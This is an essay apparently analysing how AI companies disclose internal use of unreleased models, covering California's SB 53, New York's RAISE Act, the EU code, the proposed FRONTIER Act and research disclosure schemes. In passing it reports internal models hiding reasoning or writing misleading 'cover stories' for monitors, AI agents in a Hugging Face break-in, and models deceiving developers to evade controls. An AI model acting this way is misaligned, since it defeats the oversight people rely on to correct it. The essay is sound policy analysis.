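Governments and companies face a similar problem when they attach safety requirements to launches. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued against tying requirements to launches. He was writing mainly about what companies should have to disclose and when, but he thought the same question arose for other safety requirements.

Launches are a convenient time for disclosure because companies already test models and publish system cards then, but they are also rushed. If an unfinished report can delay a launch, Greenblatt expects staff to be under enormous pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. By launch day, employees have very likely been using the model for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. He thinks most of the risk comes from internal deployment, and worries that rules tied to launches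 would encourage people to believe that a model is safe until its release. Such rules are also poorly suited to models that never launch. He considers those models especially important if a company's internal models are far ahead of its public ones, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports or, as a second choice, reports due by a deadline such as a month after each launch. The next quarterly report would also have to cover any unreleased model that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones, if staff had used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only above a certain capability level, and companies could delay publication. He thinks a delay of a few months would probably be acceptable unless progress had sped up massively.

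Greenblatt does not want to require a report before internal deployment begins. That would make the rush worse, and companies would resist disclosing models they had not yet released. The start of internal deployment would also be hard to define, because training and internal use are becoming more complicated. Under his timetable, the public has to judge a new model by evidence about an older one. He accepts this drawback while progress is gradual, provided that a company's safeguards would also be good enough for the models it might train over the next several months, ideally six. If automated research made progress much faster, companies could not maintain that margin and would have to report more often.

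This is slow for rivals who want to police a pacing agreement. If staff start using a model just after one quarterly report, the next report is three months away, and a three-month delay in publishing it would mean that rivals find out after six months. The earlier worked example allowed nine months for discovery, but only one month if a secret lead had weakened retaliation.

Demanding checks before a release may also discourage a company from releasing a model that it can use internally without any checks. In the extreme case, sometimes called a secret intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly build better AI systems while the public sees only the old ones. One suggested remedy is to audit the whole organisation, including its rules on when to test models and what to disclose, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model.

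### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in which its leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a broader case against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. Automation would help them, since fewer employees would need to know.

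Kokotajlo fears that only a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is an AI with the wrong goals that the people in charge mistakenly believe is safe. If they did make it safe, they would have unprecedented power and could use the AI to take over the government.

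He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through espionage, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while Congress was not told about it. If he is right, a limit on releases can't make companies try much harder, but it can still give their researchers more chips.

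Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly that they won't train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached certain test scores, the company would publish its best internal results and explain why it thought it was not endangering the public. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was still using internally. He does not propose publishing the weights, because he fears that would help terrorists.

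Critics object that so much openness would help competitors by showing them which lines of research work and by helping them raise money. Defenders reply that people in the industry and its investors often already know roughly what is happening, so the public would learn more from disclosure than competitors would. The disagreement is over how much disclosure would speed up competitors, and whether companies spend less on safety when the race is close. Kokotajlo is more confident about the dangers of secrecy than about the remedies he proposes.

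### Keeping the best models inside

In November 2026, Mills described a debate in which some people saw reserving frontier models for internal deployment as a solution. Companies could still let outsiders benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

Such a policy would in effect limit releases indefinitely. It would make misuse by outsiders harder, but revenue from those products could pay for more research, so lost sales would slow the company less.

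Anthropic denies that keeping a model internal makes it safe, and told Axios that its responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, since an unreleased prototype did most of it. Internal models may also do kinds of damage that public ones can't. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests and security controls, and that one that misbehaved could corrupt the training of its successors. Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company's own staff may therefore struggle to tell whether an internal model is behaving well.

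Some insiders want companies to stop training new models. That would slow the race in a way that limiting models to internal use would not, but rivals would have trouble confirming that training had stopped.

Under a proposal that Willison quotes on his blog, the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. This would remove the leader's private advantage, but a dangerous model would reach far more people. Everyone else would also have to trust the leader to keep the agreement.

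### Rewarding only what can be measured

Employers have long faced a version of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality, or its workers may neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

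In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the burden of the work depends only on the total attention the worker gives it. A higher reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure those other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

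A pacing agreement would require companies to hold back both launches and internal research, but rivals could reliably punish only early launches. Computing power corresponds to the worker's attention in the theory, because chips that aren't serving customers are available for research. By the theory's logic, penalties for early launches should be weaker. That would be a mistake for dangerous models, because holding back their launch protects the public whether or not it slows the race.

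Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer who can't measure one duty can restrict the activities that compete with it. An agreement could likewise restrict how companies use the computing power that a delay frees up, for example by reserving it for existing customers or for safety research. Drawing on its experience in August, OpenAI similarly suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use computing power that comes under new controls.

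Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. An AI company that rents chips to serve its customers could agree to return some of them during a delay, and the supplier could confirm the return. If the company kept the chips and only promised not to use them for research, its rivals would again have to trust that promise.

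## What companies already have to report about internal use

Governments can demand information that rivals cannot get. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI companies to report to the state on the risks of using their own models internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A company that secretly broke a promise about internal research might have to tell an official part of what it was doing. But the official would have to keep the report confidential, and it would cover the risk of disasters, not the speed of research.

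### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The published framework need not mention any particular model.

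A company has to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This transparency report, which can be part of a system card, gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily and the company did not plan to release, therefore needed no such report. Even for a released model, the company doesn't have to disclose how long its staff had been using it, so a rival can't tell from the report when internal use began.

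The exception for evaluation is open to interpretation. Some partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. No report was due during those weeks if they were mainly evaluating the model, but one was arguably due if they were mainly using it to repair their own software.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule, which doesn't require the office's consent. The company doesn't have to send the assessment itself or the test results behind it.

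The summary has to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A company that had doubled the pace of its research with an unreleased model would not have to mention this unless it bore on such a risk, so even the regulator may not learn of the speedup, which is what a partner in a pacing agreement would most want to know about.

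The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't request them. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual, anonymised report on incidents. It does not have to publish anything similar about the summaries, including how many it received.

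Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it and say whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are also exempt from public records requests.

The 15-day deadline applies to a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy a company's best unreleased model without the company having to report it under this rule. The deadline also applies if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody is known to have been hurt in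 the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether the agents' behavior counted as this kind of deception.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. Even if a company committed several violations, the bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fines.

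Two other provisions could help rivals more than the summaries do. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the company's own framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives rivals some reason to believe what a company volunteers on those subjects. A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its framework, so it could make a limit on internal research legally binding by including it there as a safeguard. It would have to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so rivals would learn if it formally dropped the limit, though not if it secretly broke it. A company can avoid being bound in this way by putting its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

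The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but its special protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who uses a new model to write training code probably falls outside that group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even protected employees may take their concerns only to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to a competitor or a journalist. Breaking a promise to a rival is not in itself a danger to the public or a violation of SB 53, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

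### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the Governor rewrote it largely to follow California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has had to file anything under it. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's, with confidential summaries due every quarter.

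New York's act is stricter than California's in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. The office will therefore know which companies it oversees, but not which models they use internally. The act has no whistleblower provisions like California's, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Rivals will gain little from it, because the public documents are much the same as those California already requires.

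The European Union comes closer to asking about AI research automation directly. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet them. Under Measure 7.1 of the code's safety chapter, a company that signs must describe how a model has been used and how it expects people to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A partner in a pacing agreement would find that description very useful. But the company provides it in a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office when it places the model on the market, and the public gets a summary at most.

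Kwon and Casper explain that if a model stays inside the company, the regulator mainly has the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The company must also report serious incidents throughout the model's life. European officials may therefore know about a company's policy and its serious incidents but little about the models it uses internally.

Whether the AI Act covers purely internal models is also disputed. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying them "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify. But the act treats systems and models separately, and for general-purpose models, its scope clause mentions only placing them on the market.

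Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Employees generally need tools and access to company systems to do real work with a model, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the act covers most models in operational use inside companies. But the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its AI research assistant fits this exception, and a regulator could answer that a model that writes the code and training data for the next product is essential to providing it.

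Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, and no court has settled the question. The regulator's answer seems weak for a tool that a few researchers are trying out, but much stronger for a model that writes most of a company's code, because automation will be harder to call inessential the more a company automates its research.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and European rules with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

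California and New York both expect companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. This gap in scope is narrower for California's quarterly summaries, which companies must send whether or not the use is extensive. The federal bill has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company that trained a very large model solely to automate its own research would probably have to cooperate, but the ban could never take effect.

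Another gap is that the rules don't account well for models changing between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February, connects it to new tools and changes how staff work with it. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary may mention the result, but without the underlying data. The European code handles this better on paper because it requires new assessments when a model's capabilities or access change materially, though the developer still judges which changes are material.

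The remaining gap in the federal bill is that officials might need a developer's own information to find out that the law covers it. Once they knew that, they could demand almost anything from the developer. Kwon and Casper suggest that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without detection unless an employee spoke out or the company released it. New York's register partly solves this by identifying companies, but officials already know who the leading laboratories are. Officials may still not know that a particular model exists, and so don't know to ask about it.

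California's summaries don't close that gap, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no way to verify them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal on internal use is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. After the Hugging Face incident, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language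 in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act appears to have still been a proposal in December.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive confidential summaries of internal-use risk from companies every three months. A company could use a different schedule only with the official's agreement. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. The bill defines an incident much more broadly than California's law does, because it includes any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A company would find it much harder to leave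 a break-in like the one at Hugging Face out of its reports.

The bill's rules on outside assessment would help rivals most. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The assessor would examine risks from internal use as well as from releases, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, and the company would have 30 days to publish the report with sensitive parts removed. If a company began a prohibited kind of research just after one report, rivals might wait about seven months for the next, which would be far too late if a secret lead had weakened retaliation. The report might not mention the research, because the assessor would be judging whether the company was controlling catastrophic risk,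 and the company could redact trade secrets.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals possible. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape it by using the model to train a successor. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so rivals might not learn of a suspension until several weeks after it began.

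The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that, despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

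Unless Congress changed the timing, companies could stop reporting to California before most of the federal duties began. The override has no delay, but companies would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and longer to hire an assessor if the government was slow to license any.

The table compares the four sets of rules. Rivals see only what the public sees under each of them.

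| Rules | What a regulator learns about internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | What rivals and the public learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments, every three months by default | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | General procedures, then a report on each deployed model | In force |
| RAISE Act | A similar quarterly summary, and a register of developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Much the same as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
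| EU Code of Practice | Procedures; a model's use in building other models once it is on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A summary at most | In force for companies that signed it |
| FRONTIER Act | A quarterly summary, and an outside assessment at least every six months | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Procedures, reports on deployed models and redacted outside assessments | Proposed |

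### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. On November 16, 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face began, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

A lawsuit can uncover information that no routine report contains, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records. The state's lawyers might learn how staff were using the prototype, which METR's investigation did not cover. The public and OpenAI's rivals can follow the case, but companies commonly ask courts to seal trade secrets. A trial could also be years away, and by then a rival would have little use for an account of OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026.

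The suit may still deter other companies, since it raises the expected cost of an accident that hurts someone outside the company. It does much less to deter a company from quietly breaking a pacing promise, because that leaves no victim to sue. The FRONTIER Act would let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so suits based on those laws could continue even if SB 53 were no longer in force.

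### What companies volunteer

Rivals currently learn more about internal models from what companies choose to publish than from what the law requires. Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example. The August 2026 report revealed Model 2, which SB 53 did not require the company to disclose publicly. It also revealed the contractors' use of models without biological weapons filters. SC Media reported that Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that its models would tamper with internal systems.

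A competitor could tell from the report that Anthropic had an internal model more capable than its public ones, and roughly how much better it was on one test, but not what share of the work Model 2 was doing on the next model. The public learned about a risk that no product launch would have revealed. A regulator could compare the report with Anthropic's confidential summary, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements gave the company a legal reason to be careful about its claims. METR, which reviewed part of the report in October, also saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

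OpenAI's figures from September 2026 give more information about research and less about models. The ratio of agents' workdays to human workdays is unusually close to what a pacing agreement would need to measure, and rivals learned it within weeks. But agents' hours are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a day on work that a good researcher would have skipped. The figures give the public evidence that automation inside the company is well under way. A regulator would need the underlying logs to check whether OpenAI had counted everything, and SB 53 does not require the company to send them.

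Google DeepMind gave a more modest account in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

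If that is right, rivals have less reason to fear that Google is secretly pulling ahead through automated research. But they can't inspect the index, and a company that had promised to limit automation would have a strong incentive to report that automation was achieving little. Google's statements also differ. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Both accounts may be true. AI could be doing much of the work while research gets harder, so that overall progress stays steady, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Rivals, voters and regulators would have trouble telling from the statements alone which explanation is right.

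The companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic has published the share of its merged code that Claude writes, OpenAI has published the hours its agents work, and Google has published the share of code changes that need human help. A laboratory where AI writes 80 percent of the code could be more or less automated than one where agents work three days for every human day. Because each company chose its own measure, a rival can't use these figures to tell which company is automating its research fastest. Nor can a rival reliably follow one company from quarter to quarter, because each company can stop publishing its figures at any time.

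## Proposals for disclosing internal deployment

If every AI company had to answer the same questions on the same dates, rivals could at least compare the answers. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several such schemes, which differ in what companies would disclose, when, and to whom. Most of the drafters want to prevent disasters rather than enforce a slowdown, so a scheme can be good for safety and still give competitors little evidence of whether another company is keeping its promises.

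### What companies would disclose

Charnock and colleagues have written the most detailed list of questions, sorted into four categories. The table shows some of them and adds what a rival could learn from the answers.

| Category | Sample questions about models in internal use | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do they relate to the public models? In which areas are they much better? What share of the company's internal AI use do they account for? | How far ahead the company is |
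| Usage | Which tasks do they do? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Whether they do work that a promise forbids |
| Safeguards | How does the company monitor them? Has it tested whether a model can fool the monitors? | How careful the company is |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | What the company's own rules require |

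A competitor checking a pacing promise would look first at the questions about usage. But Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies may resist the full list, and they prioritize four disclosures: which worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it applies, and what share of the changes to its training pipeline human experts review.

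None of the four questions covers what work the models do. The question about human review comes closest, but a company that used AI to write all its training code could truthfully answer that people had reviewed every line. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but decided this mattered less. That may be right for safety, but a rival would need to know when use began to work out how long a breach had gone unnoticed.

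Delaney and colleagues ask each company to write a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe, and to include the strongest counterarguments. The case has to cover two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the company presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

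For a misbehaving model, evidence about means covers whether it could do serious harm without the company noticing. Evidence about motive includes tests in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Evidence about opportunity covers the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it. For a malicious insider, the evidence is how much the model adds to what the person could do with public tools, how the company vets its staff, and who has access to what. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on a lack of means will weaken as models improve, and that in the long run companies will rely mostly on showing that a model has no motive to cause harm, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

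Their list of evidence about means includes several figures that would interest a pacing partner. One is the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete. Another compares the computing power used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the computing power used for experiments by people. A third compares the cost of running models for research with researchers' salaries. A company that published the split between AI-designed and human-designed experiments every quarter would show its rivals fairly directly how far it had automated its research.

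*AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrates on how a company governs itself. Stix and colleagues propose extending safety frameworks to internal use, with rules on who may use a model and for what, and a body inside the company to oversee those rules. The company would share selected information with outsiders such as governments. If it published a rule against using a model to build its successor, rivals would have a clear promise to hold it to. But they would not know whether its staff had followed the rule if the company reported that only to a government.

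In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far companies have automated AI research and for the effects on progress and oversight. They want companies and outside organisations to start tracking these metrics. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. If a company spends $4 billion on computing power and $1 billion on research staff, the share is 80 percent. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the share also rises when a company buys more chips for a larger training run. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track how researchers spend their time, along with incidents in which AI systems subvert the work they are doing.

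*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a harder problem with all such figures, which is that nobody has settled what value would be too high. It gives Anthropic as an example of a company that has published measures of automation without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits. It also examines Chan and colleagues' suggestion that companies review past defects in their AI-assisted work, including how serious they were and how long they took to find. These figures arrive late, because a company can't count a defect until somebody finds it. The missing threshold is less of a problem for a pacing agreement, since the parties would set their own, but they would need to agree on the measure first.

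Some measures are also easier to audit than others. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, relies mainly on auditable figures. Companies would report the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research and development. They could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. OpenAI's ratio of agents' workdays to human workdays would probably count as such an estimate.

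The companies would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether the review was meaningful. Review would count as meaningful only if the reviewer could step in before the company used the output, had enough information to judge it, and had time to assess each item. One engineer approving thousands of changes a day would not meet this test.

### When they would report

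Disclosing internal deployment on the day a model is publicly released is convenient but often too late, which is why Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports. Other proposals set disclosure deadlines based on when something changes inside the company.

Delaney and colleagues have worked out their triggers in the most detail. A company first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. The system could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If it does pose a higher risk, the company asks whether its last safety case still holds. When the means, motive or opportunity for harm has grown, or a serious incident has surprised the company, the company has 14 days to send the regulator an update. The update is comprehensive if the safety case largely no longer holds, and shorter if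 only part of it fails. If the safety case still holds, the company reports again three months after its last report and may mostly repeat that report.

These triggers suit their purpose, but they would leave a gap in a pacing agreement. Once a company releases its best model, that model no longer poses a higher risk than its public ones, so it drops out of the scheme even if it later does most of the company's research. Charnock and colleagues would avoid this gap by requiring a report every 90 days or whenever a company significantly changes how it uses its models, whichever comes sooner. They would count a new kind of privileged task as a significant change even if the old safety case covered it, so a model that started writing training code would trigger a report. They admit that nobody has yet defined a "significant" change, and that frequent reports might tempt companies to rush.

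Others want scrutiny before internal use starts. In a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". A report before deployment gives the earliest warning, but it can describe only how the company plans to use the model.

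Companies could also be required to report when the gap between their internal and public models passes a limit, measured in months or test scores. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a related trigger based on the automation of research. Policymakers would identify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Above the threshold, they would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff out of those activities and into serving customers, building applications, or making automated research safer. A limit on releases would shift chips the other way. IFP's proposal would work only if companies disclosed each research activity separately.

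Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much the timing matters. Staff could use the model from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7. The table assumes the company reports on the last permitted day.

| When a report is due | Date | Days before the announcement | What it could have contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use begins | February 24 | 42 | Planned uses, safeguards and early test results |
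| Four business days after a material change in research automation | March 2, if the model's arrival counted as such a change | 36 | The first measured effects on research |
| 14 days after the old safety case fails | March 10 | 28 | A new safety case and two weeks of experience |
| When the gap reaches 30 days | March 26 | 12 | A month of actual use |
| At the end of each calendar quarter | March 31 | 7 | Five weeks of actual use |
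| At launch | April 7 | 0 | The whole six weeks, if the company chose to describe them |

The quarterly deadline fell within the six weeks of internal use by luck. Six weeks is less than half a quarter, so if a model's internal use starts on a random day, a quarterly deadline has only about a 46 percent chance of falling within that period. Otherwise, the first quarterly report comes after the launch. If a model never launches, a quarterly report may be the first news of it.

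All of these dates fall well within the nine months that the earlier example allowed for discovery. If a secret lead had weakened retaliation enough to cut that limit to one month, the quarterly report and the launch would both have come too late. The 14-day rule would still have met the limit, provided that rivals were among those informed.

### Who would see the answers

Most of these proposals would not make the full reports public. Charnock and colleagues suggest a general report for the public, with sensitive parts removed, and a fuller one for a regulator or a trusted evaluator such as METR. For now, they leave companies to decide what goes in each report. Delaney and colleagues also favour public summaries but would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex.

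Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed the most complete plan for reporting to a government. It would apply to companies that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. The group borrowed this schedule from the rules for publicly traded American companies, which must file quarterly accounts and announce major events within four business days.

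The AI filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, unlike stock market filings, which shareholders can read. The public would get summaries of only one of the four categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight, because the group considers it the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to the public. The government would also publish periodic reports that combined the companies' figures. Companies would face penalties for knowingly lying or failing to keep the required records, but not for honest mistakes they corrected or for truthful disclosures alone.

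That last protection makes sense for a regulator that wants candour, but it would also let a company break a pacing promise to its rivals, report its conduct accurately to the government and face no consequences, because the rivals would never see the filing. A regulator could fix this by publishing one extra line for each company, stating whether its filings were consistent with any public limit it had adopted. A company that wanted to break its promise in secret would then have to lie to the government as well as to its competitors.

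In October the group proposed a framework on the same subject. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), the framework would require major developers to report whether and how much their existing AI helps build its successors, so that federal officials could see an accelerating cycle of progress if one began. DiMolfetta (2026) noted that a task force under Jay Clayton was then shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

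Congress may create an agency to receive such filings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, before Congress in early December, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act that, unlike the July version, would leave stronger state laws in force. Outside auditors may be in place sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. An auditor could receive sensitive figures under a confidentiality agreement and tell rivals only whether a company had stayed within its limits.

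### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies reasonably worry about revealing trade secrets. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run, and a description of how models fit into the training pipeline could show competitors a method they hadn't thought of. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish rounded or general figures, delay some details, and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. They point out that Anthropic has already published an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive.

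For a pacing agreement, reporting general figures is a better way to protect a laboratory's methods than delaying disclosure. A competitor learns little about those methods from knowing that AI agents used 17 percent of the laboratory's research computing power, while a figure that arrives six months late may be useless for deterring a breach.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies more to some disclosures than to others. An insider who knows exactly which activity triggers an alarm can avoid triggering it, so companies rarely publish the results when they hire hackers to try to break into their systems. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI might read a published report about the safeguards against it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods for shaping a model's behavior, which companies can usually describe without much danger, from the specific systems for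 catching violations. A rival checking a promise about research doesn't need to know how the alarms work, so the disclosures that matter most for pacing are among the safer ones to publish.

Nobody has properly estimated the cost of disclosing internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list the models its staff are using and decide how to keep the list current. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and from the summaries that California already requires. Some tests are expensive to run, so Delaney and colleagues would let companies cite recent results instead of repeating them. The cost looks small relative to a frontier laboratory's budget. Companies may lack good records more than money, as Anthropic's year of unlogged contractor chats suggests.

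Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than expense. A company that has to publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly for problems. A company may also use a competitor's disclosures to excuse its own weak practices. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a clause about less careful rivals, which the company could invoke much more easily if those rivals published their internal safeguards. Confidential review avoids both problems but leaves rivals uninformed.

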